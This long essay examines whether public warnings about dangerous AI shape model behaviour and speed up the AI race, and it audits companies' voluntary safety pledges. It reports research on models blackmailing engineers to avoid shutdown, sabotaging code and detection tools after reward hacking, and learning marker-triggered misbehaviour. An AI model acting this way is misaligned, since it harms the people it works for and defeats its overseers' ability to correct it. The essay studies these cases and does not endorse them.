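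Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied what happens when later training conflicts with the text a model was trained on earlier. They gave models of up to 110 billion parameters an invented job, choosing ships for trade routes. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair-trade charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the most profitable choice agreed, so the examples didn't show which motive was right. When the researchers later made the two conflict, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

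Then they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The rate fell to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. The opposite change also reduced the rate of profitable choices, from 92% to 46%, in a model trained on text about profit-seeking dispatchers.

If background reading about real AIs works in the same way, it matters most where later training leaves the motive unclear, and a few clear examples can override it. That should reassure people who worry about gloomy articles, but it is discouraging for developers who hope that uplifting ones will protect a model, because a handful of flawed examples in a huge training programme could undo that protection. The comparison isn't exact, since the ship charter doesn't appear in ordinary text, whereas ideas about AI appear throughout it.

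Documents can still shape large models in quite specific ways. In a follow-up from Geodesic Research, the lab behind *Alignment Pretraining*, Edward James Young reports training a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing AIs that misbehave only in a special mode, which a marker in the text switches on. The misbehaviour generalised selectively, which suggests that developers might be able to confine it.

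### Better stories as a remedy

In tests published in 2025, models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. This gave Anthropic a practical reason to take seriously the idea that writing about dangerous AI makes models more dangerous. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute Claude's behavior to a mismatch between its safety training, which had consisted mostly of conversations, and the test, in which it worked as an agent. They think Claude treated the unfamiliar situation as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better in one test when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name.

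Their first remedy was to train Claude on thousands of similar dilemmas in which it behaved well. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also explained why the bad option was wrong. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people on their own ethical problems, worked about as well and also improved Claude's results in a broader audit.

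They also had a model write documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave, and stories about admirable AIs. Together, the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories had anything to do with blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

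Kutasov and colleagues think Claude most likely learned its bad expectations from science fiction. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing science fiction from the training text. Good stories might reduce the problem whatever its cause, so any improvement from them doesn't show that science fiction was to blame. *Announcing Geodesic Research* also criticizes Anthropic for not publishing enough detail for others to repeat the work.

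These results may differ from OpenAI's because the documents were different. Anthropic's set out reasons and a whole character, while OpenAI's mostly showed an AI picking one of two actions. Anthropic also added safety training that OpenAI deliberately left out. Even so, a model that does well on one test can still misbehave in other situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in new scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude directly on dilemmas like those in the blackmail tests reduced its misbehaviour in those tests but not in a separate automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

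### Should people warn less?

Some readers of the Anthropic study concluded that people should be more careful about what they publish. *Consider keeping your threat models private* recommends limiting public discussion only of AI threats that are highly novel, hard to think of or particularly catastrophic, and otherwise favours openness. A commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* predicted that others would turn the idea into a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who worries about AI at all.

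Not writing about dangerous AI would be a very weak remedy, because each writer contributes so little text. The extra stories about AI behaving badly in Tice and colleagues' experiment came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or more than 400,000 essays of 10,000 words, and had a modest effect on a small model. Making up 1% of a commercial model's training text would take many times more. However, a text's influence may not depend only on its share of the training data. Most of the change in Hu and colleagues' study came within the first 59 million tokens, or about 4,500 such essays, though Claude's developers had to train it on them all at once. A famous warning also leads other people to write thousands of summaries and replies.

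However, developers can change the training text even if people keep writing about dangerous AI. The model that behaved best in Tice and colleagues' experiment was trained on all the usual negative writing about AI, plus extra stories. Many of these stories described the danger, showing an AI that considered the bad action and then rejected it. Adding them lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. The method requires no agreement with rivals, so a single company could plausibly adopt it under competition if it works on large models.

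Filtering is less dependable. Qureshi describes an experiment by Owain Evans's team in which a model learned innocuous facts about someone's tastes, such as a favourite composer, inferred that the person was Adolf Hitler and began identifying as him. No sensible filter would have caught those facts. The case is stronger for removing technical details of how developers monitor their models, which Tice and colleagues think could help a model work out when someone is watching. But developers can keep those details out of the training text while leaving them on the web for people to read.

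Models also learn to misbehave without warnings about AI in their training data. The model trained on almost no text about AI still made the bad choice in 31% of the article dilemmas. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) describes an experiment that trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. Afterward, the model misbehaved on about 20% of unrelated tasks, up from none before the training, giving malicious advice and saying AI should enslave humans. O'Brien, who co-wrote *Alignment Pretraining*, reports that stories about well-behaved AI didn't stop training on risky advice from causing similar misbehavior on unrelated tasks.

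Rewards can have a similar effect. In an Anthropic experiment from November 2025, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage a tool for detecting misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The researchers had first given it documents explaining how to cheat, but those alone didn't make it misbehave more broadly, which began once the model was rewarded for cheating. After standard corrective training, it looked aligned in conversation but still misbehaved when programming. One remedy the researchers tried was telling the model during training that cheating was allowed.

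If people stopped publishing warnings about AI, researchers would have less idea what to test for. Tice and colleagues, for example, built their dilemmas from published writing about AI risk, including the scenario *AI 2027*. Experiments on training text cannot show whether warnings also spur companies, investors and governments to race, because that depends on how people respond to the warnings.

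### Does treating Claude as a person make it harder to control?

Suleyman's complaint about Anthropic relies on much the same mechanism, with the developer's own documents in place of science fiction. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) objects to passages in Claude's constitution, which Anthropic uses to train Claude, that call its moral status "deeply uncertain" and encourage it to be curious about its own existence. He argues that when Claude then says it may have interests, it is repeating its training, and people mistake the repetition for evidence. He also argues that an AI that has learned to expect consideration may act as if it had rights, and that an AI more capable than humanity might be impossible to control if it believed it was unjustly confined.

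The point about circular evidence is sound, because an AI trained to express uncertainty about its inner life will express it whether or not it has one. It is much less certain that such training would lead to loss of control. Suleyman cites the agents that attacked Hugging Face and asks readers to imagine that they had also believed they had feelings. But those were OpenAI's agents, and they deceived and coordinated without any training on Claude's constitution. In the blackmail transcripts that Kutasov and colleagues published, the typical blackmailing model reasoned that shutdown would prevent it from achieving its assigned goal, and didn't appeal to any rights of its own.

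Anthropic is betting that a model trained on human writing will have human-like habits anyway, so the developer should choose which ones. Amodei wants Claude to think of itself as an ethical, balanced person and to face questions about its existence without taking extreme actions, according to a passage from *The Adolescence of Technology* quoted by Glenn Lockwood. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* describes how the constitution asks Claude to treat its values as its own and not to act from pressure or fear. For the same reason, Kutasov and colleagues included stories in which an AI sets healthy boundaries and copes calmly with criticism, hoping that Claude would generalise as a psychologically healthy person would. But they admit that any stories about kind AIs might have worked just as well.

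Some evidence suggests that giving models reasons works better than giving them bare commands. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares versions of an open OpenAI model trained on different kinds of constitution. In one test, two versions trained on rules took harmful actions in 9.6% and 6.5% of samples, compared with 2.4% for the original model. A third version, whose training grounded the rules in values, did so in 3.7%, which wasn't clearly worse than the original. But all three versions were better than the original at refusing harmful requests disguised as maths problems, so a developer that ran only that test would have thought the rules had worked.

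Suleyman objects most strongly to telling a model that it might be conscious, which a developer can avoid while still giving the model values. However, *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* conjectures that if a model is trained to deny any inner life and those denials misrepresent its internal states, the dishonesty could spread to other subjects, as it did after the training on insecure code. This is only an analogy, and it assumes that the model has preferences to misreport, which Suleyman rejects. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same values, include the passages about moral status for only one, and compare how often each resists shutdown.

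## The historical record: have warnings sped up the race?

In his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton described a healthy bank whose customers hear a rumour that it is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their savings, and because no bank can pay everyone at once, it fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He also recognised the opposite, now usually called a self-defeating prophecy, in which people's reaction to a prediction prevents it from coming true. If a town builds a wall in time after a flood warning, it stays dry, and some residents will conclude that the forecasters were wrong.

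Merton's definition doesn't quite fit the charge against people who warn about AI. If advanced AI was always going to be hard to control, their belief was true from the start, and at worst they brought the danger closer. The claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence better matches the bank rumour. It may have been false when Americans began making it, but it could become true if both governments act on it.

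The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that "doomers" wanted to slow AI down and "instead have only accelerated it". He argues that their predictions of imminent AGI gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival. Salon (2024) had already blamed an earlier generation of people whose books, blog posts and conferences popularised the idea of AGI. Many of them went on to work for the leading companies.

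Marcus blames exaggeration as much as fear. In his view, doomers oversold weak systems, and officials came to want something that didn't exist. Later events have weakened that part of his argument. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Giella describes as widely considered the hardest unsolved problem in mathematics. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct the next day, using software that checks every step. Governments and investors would probably have noticed systems that capable even without the warnings, though perhaps not as early.

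### Founders who wanted to get there first

The clearest evidence comes from the OpenAI founders' emails, many of which became public through a lawsuit between Musk and Altman. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these and others that OpenAI released itself. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI, with safety as a "first-class requirement".

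To arrive at that plan, Altman had to both fear the technology and believe that nobody could stop it. Amodei and Wang now attack that belief. Altman was also working on a letter about regulation, but he planned to hold it back until the lab was under way.

OpenAI's founders were most afraid that a single person or company would control AI. Musk wrote in April 2016 that it was wise to be cautious and keep any one company or person from controlling AI, adding, "That is why we created OpenAI." According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Musk worried that Hassabis, whose company DeepMind belonged to Google, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Within two years, OpenAI's founders had the same fear about each other. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes a 2017 email in which co-founders warned Musk that OpenAI's structure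 could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

The rivalry raised researchers' pay almost immediately. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers", and the next day OpenAI added $100,000 to the salary of every founding staff member. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and told Greg Brockman to offer recruits more.

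In January 2016, an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that giving away AI research might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the meantime. The founders had already planned some precautions. In a November 2015 email published by OpenAI, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that could compromise humanity's safety.

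Altman's first email is good evidence of what he was thinking, because it was private and he wrote it before there was anyone to recruit. The emails are still an incomplete record, since the parties to a lawsuit chose which ones to release. Founders also have reasons to sound noble, such as recruiting. Musk wrote that the whole point of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract talent.

There is less evidence about Anthropic's founding. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says only that researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace of progress left to start the company, which fits Amodei's account of betting on a race to the top. Musk took a similar path in 2023, when he both signed an open letter calling for a pause and founded xAI. So fear of a careless or domineering rival helped create at least two frontier companies, and arguably three. In Armstrong and colleagues'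 model, more teams usually make a race more dangerous. Amodei would reply that a careful newcomer can improve everyone's standards.

The computer scientist Cal Newport describes another harm in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. He argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning care less about the damage they do along the way. That could be especially true of people who sincerely believe it, since someone who only wants to get rich has less of an excuse for the damage.

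### Does talk of extinction sell shares?

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings about AI's danger also advertise its power. He reasons that a machine capable of wiping out civilisation could surely handle work emails, and that trillion-dollar companies need to be selling something extraordinary. He accepts that the people issuing the warnings may be sincere. Karpf goes further in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, writing that insiders do believe what they say, though he sees no reason for the rest of us to believe them.

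In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had filed preliminary papers for share sales, and in the same month both sharpened their warnings about recursive self-improvement. The timing made people suspicious, but critics quoted in The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* disagreed about the purpose of the warnings. Sacks thought Anthropic was spreading fear to get regulation that would sideline its competitors. Marcus called the talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing" intended to calm a public backlash. Both explanations differ from Serazio's, and they are hard to combine, because an investor who wants to own the most powerful technology in history shouldn't be pleased to hear that its maker might stop building it.

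Anthropic's initial public offering on 19 November was the largest on record, and it followed months of the company's own warnings. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The price rose 17% on the first day, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion.

Warnings of catastrophe clearly didn't frighten investors away, but it is much harder to show that they attracted any. Share prices are weak evidence either way, because interest rates, oil prices and much else also move them. *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company's shares fell below the offer price within a week. By 4 December they were about 45% above it. Amodei published his second pacing essay between those dates, so a supporter of Serazio's theory could credit the essay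 with the recovery. But Lennard notes that AI shares fell in September, during the first wave of warnings, and *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, lost its whole gain for 2026 in the week of Wang's warning.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out the day after the share sale. The proof was a far more direct advertisement of AI's power than a prediction of doom, but the shares still fell below the offer price within days.

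Investors may have expected businesses to keep paying for Claude, or wanted shares in one of the few listed companies that do little besides frontier AI. They have also valued Nvidia in the trillions, although Huang puts the risk of AI ending the world at zero. Anthropic had to publish some of the warnings whatever it hoped to gain from them, because American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose serious risks. But Amodei's essays go well beyond that requirement.

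In his own research on more than seventy AI commercials, Serazio found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, which hints that companies sell AI to consumers in a different way. One share sale can't properly test the marketing theory. That would require comparing investors' interest in companies with similar products and revenue, only some of which talk about extinction.

### The race with China

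Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the risks of an AI race from the risks of talking about one. They worry that developers will cut corners on safety and that conflict will become more likely, and they suggest describing AI development in ways that encourage collaboration. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, similarly warned that the perception of a race would prompt everyone to rush out unsafe systems. That warning came from a sceptic about robot uprisings, so people can accept the argument without fearing loss of control.

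Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), concluding that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In a longer passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

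China's published plans support him. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. But the heads of several Chinese AI companies want to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues also limit their claim to how China behaves in public. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips, partly because of American export controls, so it is hard to know whether China has chosen not to race or is unable to.

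US companies have found the story of a race with China useful for almost a decade. According to Transformer, Altman warned intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later decided that it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". In January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that America must win "the AI War".

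Politicians adopted the argument. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a project like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how Trump rescinded Joe Biden's order requiring basic safety reporting from AI companies, and six months later published a plan titled "Winning the Race". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this exchange of safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* adds that talk of an arms race wins American companies their government's support.

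Most of these people were warning about China, often to defeat safety rules, and few were warning about loss of control. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Many of the people who fear extinction wanted the laws this campaign opposed, so it would be unfair to blame them for its success.

The two groups do share the idea that whoever builds AGI first could dominate everyone else for good. Transformer reports that this idea became popular in Washington after the release of ChatGPT and helped shape Biden's policy of restricting China's chips. Jason Matheny, who worked on the export controls, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. In 2024 Amodei proposed that allied countries scale up AI quickly while denying chips to rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, called for a trillion-dollar construction programme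 to beat China, partly because a healthy lead would leave time to get safety right. He then started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

The Transformer article is the best evidence that worry about advanced AI influenced governments in ways that intensified the rivalry. The account is more credible because it embarrasses Transformer's main funder, which also gave money to some of the organisations whose influence the article criticises.

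One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors writes in Transformer that the race story could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". For that to happen, China would have to respond by racing. The most direct evidence so far is an anecdote from Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America. She was in Shanghai when Trump's plan came out, and a Chinese participant at a meeting there said that its opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. The process would start this way, but one conversation is weak evidence.

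Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025), an essay by a Tsinghua University scholar, suggests that warnings may fail to slow the race rather than speed it up. It argues that governments compete over whose definition of AI risk will prevail. America's focus on frontier models makes Silicon Valley an essential partner, Europe's focus on ethics suits its experience as a regulator, and China presents safety as a global public good. Officials can therefore agree at a conference that the danger is grave and still compete as before.

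### Precautions that followed the warnings

Warnings have also led to precautions. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments, and hundreds of experts and executives signed a statement putting the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England signed a declaration on AI safety. In May 2024 they agreed to build a network of public AI safety institutes, which they launched six months later. In the Biden administration, officials who took AGI seriously produced both the safety reporting rules and the chip controls, so the same concern led to both precaution and rivalry.

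Trump cancelled the reporting rules, but states have since passed their own laws. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents since January 2026, and that New York's similar law takes effect a year later.

The warnings of September 2026 seem to have worked faster. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that researchers may use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but people outside the labs increasingly hear it as a safety alarm. It compares this to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. On 14 September Trump called the risks a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Fifteen days later he signed the White House accord with the leading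 developers, and by December six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face had also alarmed people that summer, so these steps can't be credited to the warnings alone, and the accord remains voluntary.

The same kind of evidence that links warnings to OpenAI or the chip controls also links them to the safety institutes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. This makes sense if a government expects to lose control of whatever it builds, because it then has little to gain by finishing first. But a government that fears only its rival's superintelligence has a strong reason to hurry. Warnings should therefore speed up a race less if they stress the danger to the winner than if they stress the winner's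 power.

### Would the race have happened anyway?

By the time OpenAI launched, large companies were already competing for AI researchers. In February 2016 Brockman listed what competitors were paying. Facebook had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year, Google was paying another $165,000 in cash plus $600,000 in shares, and Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash. Nothing in the emails suggests that fear of extinction motivated these offers. AI was valuable for advertising, search and phones, and it would have become more valuable even if nobody had worried about losing control of it.

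The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* finds Amodei's remedies too modest for someone who really expects civilisation to be at risk within a couple of years, but it also argues that AI company leaders who wanted to stop couldn't. Their employees would join competitors, investors would sue, valuations would collapse and China would carry on. If so, warnings can't have made much difference to the speed of the race.

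AI Impacts, a research group, weakens this argument by pointing out that many people can be building AI very fast even if going fast isn't in each person's own best interest. People who assume that their rivals will never stop tend to give up on coordination without trying it, much as Altman did in 2015. The claim that the race was inevitable may therefore help keep it going.

Motives and lobbying are documented, so it is fairly certain that fear of other people's AI contributed to the founding of OpenAI, and that companies used fear of China to win money and resist regulation. It is much less certain that AI would have arrived significantly later without the warnings, because nobody can observe how the years since 2015 would have gone without them. Google had the money and researchers to build it alone, though it might have moved more slowly if no start-up had released ChatGPT. Even a difference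 of a year or two would matter, since that is about as much time as Amodei hopes to gain by pacing.

### Attention to present harms

Other critics worry less about whether warnings speed up AI than about the problems they draw attention away from. Lennard sees the talk of apocalypse as a distraction from existing harms, and finds the timing of the September warnings suspicious because they arrived as opposition to data centres was spreading and schools were banning AI from classrooms. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging app Signal, told AFP that the real danger is the present one of lost jobs, wider surveillance and concentrated power. O'Sullivan complains that governments set up frontier-AI taskforces while the laws that protect workers and limit algorithmic surveillance remain inadequate.

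In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball objects to journalists treating AI developers as the natural authorities on AI's future. He describes a BBC *Newsnight* interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI. Hinton said it was "not unreasonable" to estimate the chance of human extinction at more than 10%, and the presenter replied only that she was stunned. Ball is right that building a technology doesn't make someone an expert on how societies will respond to it, and that an interviewer should ask where such a number comes from.

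Ball's claim that the AI industry imposed the extinction story is less convincing. He himself mentions Stephen Hawking's warnings and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which was published in 2014, before OpenAI existed. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely.

Officials and the press have limited time, so attention to extinction probably leaves less for surveillance. But state attorneys general sued over ChatGPT's alleged harm to its users in October 2026, only five weeks after Coxon's resignation had set off the extinction debate. The classroom bans and the opposition to data centres that Lennard cites also grew after three years of prominent warnings. Perhaps both would have been stronger without the competition for attention. If so, warnings may have helped AI companies move faster by sparing them rules on surveillance, labour or data centres, an effect that neither Marcus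 nor Serazio describes.

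## Audits of what companies voluntarily promised

Most of the precautions AI companies took after the warnings of 2023 were promises. That July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, share what they learned about risks and report publicly on what the models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

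At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, many of them the same ones, made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which it considered a risk intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. This was probably the closest the industry had come to agreeing on restraint, but each company chose its own thresholds and nobody could penalise a company that ignored them.

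Outsiders have since tried to check whether companies kept these promises and whether signing changed what they did.

### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, audited the White House commitments. The commitments were too vague to score as written, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company takes steps to protect children. A company earned a point for each indicator if material it had released by the end of 2024 showed that it did what the indicator described. The researchers searched for this material by hand and with an AI search tool, and did not count leaks, press reports or outside analyses.

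The average score was 53%, or about 16 points out of 30. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. Earlier signers tended to score higher. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, also did better, taking the top six places with at least 60% each.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The average score was 17%. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored any points, and the other eleven companies got zero.

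Some of those zeros are less alarming than they look. Wang and colleagues point out that several signers build few models of their own. Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time. A company with excellent security also has good reason not to describe it publicly.

### What a public record leaves out

A zero can therefore mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept it without saying so publicly. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues accept this but think it is fair to judge companies by what they disclose, because the companies made the promises in public and say they support transparency.

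The opposite mistake matters more for safety. A company gets its point for testing models if its documents show that it tests them, whether or not anyone acts on the results. In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). This happened well after the audit, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's score of 83%, but an audit of published documents would have missed it.

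The scoring also favours companies that publish a lot. Seven of the 30 indicators concern public reporting and only three concern the security of weights, so a company that left its weights unguarded would lose at most a tenth of its marks. None of the indicators covers whether a company would delay or withhold a model, so a company could score 100% while developing and releasing models as fast as it liked.

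The voluntary commitments of July 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. For companies that signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. Under either version, a company could keep to the letter of the commitments without testing any model it was already selling.

It's also hard to know whether signing made any difference. The audit covers only companies that signed, and the highest scorers were already doing some of what they promised. OpenAI, for example, had published a long account of GPT-4's dangers four months before its commitment to the White House. Wang and colleagues suggest that after making future promises, companies should publish a report, perhaps six months later, on what they have done and whether they would have done it anyway.

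### Nine companies, mostly poor grades

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is a broader and more recent comparison. Reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using American school grades. These are the overall grades and the grades for three of the six areas. "Existential safety" measures how well prepared a company is to control future AI that could threaten human survival.

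| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

The institute wants governments to pause AI development, so it may grade more strictly than others would. That shouldn't much affect comparisons between the columns, and every company scored higher on sharing information than on existential safety. An audit that rewards disclosure will therefore tend to make the whole industry look better.

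The index also allows a rough test of whether signing matters. Of the five lowest-ranked companies, Z.ai (then called Zhipu), xAI and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The signers got D-, D and F for their safety frameworks, and the others got D- and F. Five companies are too few to prove anything, but their grades show little benefit from signing.

The four companies at the top also signed the Seoul commitments, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit. The best evidence that the commitments had an effect is that Meta published a framework, and xAI a draft of one, within days of the February 2025 deadline. So the commitments probably did produce some documents, though the reviewers have a low opinion of them.

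Voluntary safety practices also don't seem to be improving. Of the eight companies that also appeared in the winter 2025 edition, four had lower overall grades by July and only Meta had a higher one. Mistral, the top European developer, came last even though the European Union has led on AI safety law. The Future of Life Institute calls this "European dissonance", but it is weak evidence about whether laws work, because American companies that sell in Europe must follow European rules too.

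Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. A company is unlikely to fail an audit on a promise it has withdrawn, so it matters how and why these promises changed.

### Promises with an exit

Anthropic promised in its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026 it removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It added that some of the strongest protections were very hard for a single company to achieve, that tests of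 dangerous abilities often gave ambiguous results, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular reports on its models' risks.

The worry about less careful rivals, which also makes a careful lab speed up in the race models, may well be correct. But it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The disappointment about regulation was new, and so was some of the evidence about testing. AI models had also become much more capable, which made the promise more likely to require a sacrifice from Anthropic, and a promise to pause is useful only if the company still keeps it at that point.

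In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its framework allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also remain more protective than the other developer, it says. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar exception since October 2024, along with a promise to press the US government for regulation if the company ever used it.

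The reasoning behind these exceptions works better for some dangers than for others. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's chatbot, a second equally helpful chatbot adds fairly little risk. Loss of control is different, because each system is a separate chance for something to go wrong. If two systems each have an independent 1% chance of escaping their developers' control, running the second nearly doubles the risk, from 1% to 1.99%. So when one company is careless, the others have a reason to be more careful.

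In Han and colleagues' model, conditional promises often work well, but the signers also punish anyone who signs and then cheats. Under OpenAI's clause, any reckless frontier developer could give OpenAI grounds to lower its safeguards, even a developer that never promised anything. This is plausible, since six of the nine companies in the index got an F for existential safety.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the commitment to pause that Anthropic dropped in February. The signers included the computer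 scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some signers were safety researchers, and others want AI to develop faster. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

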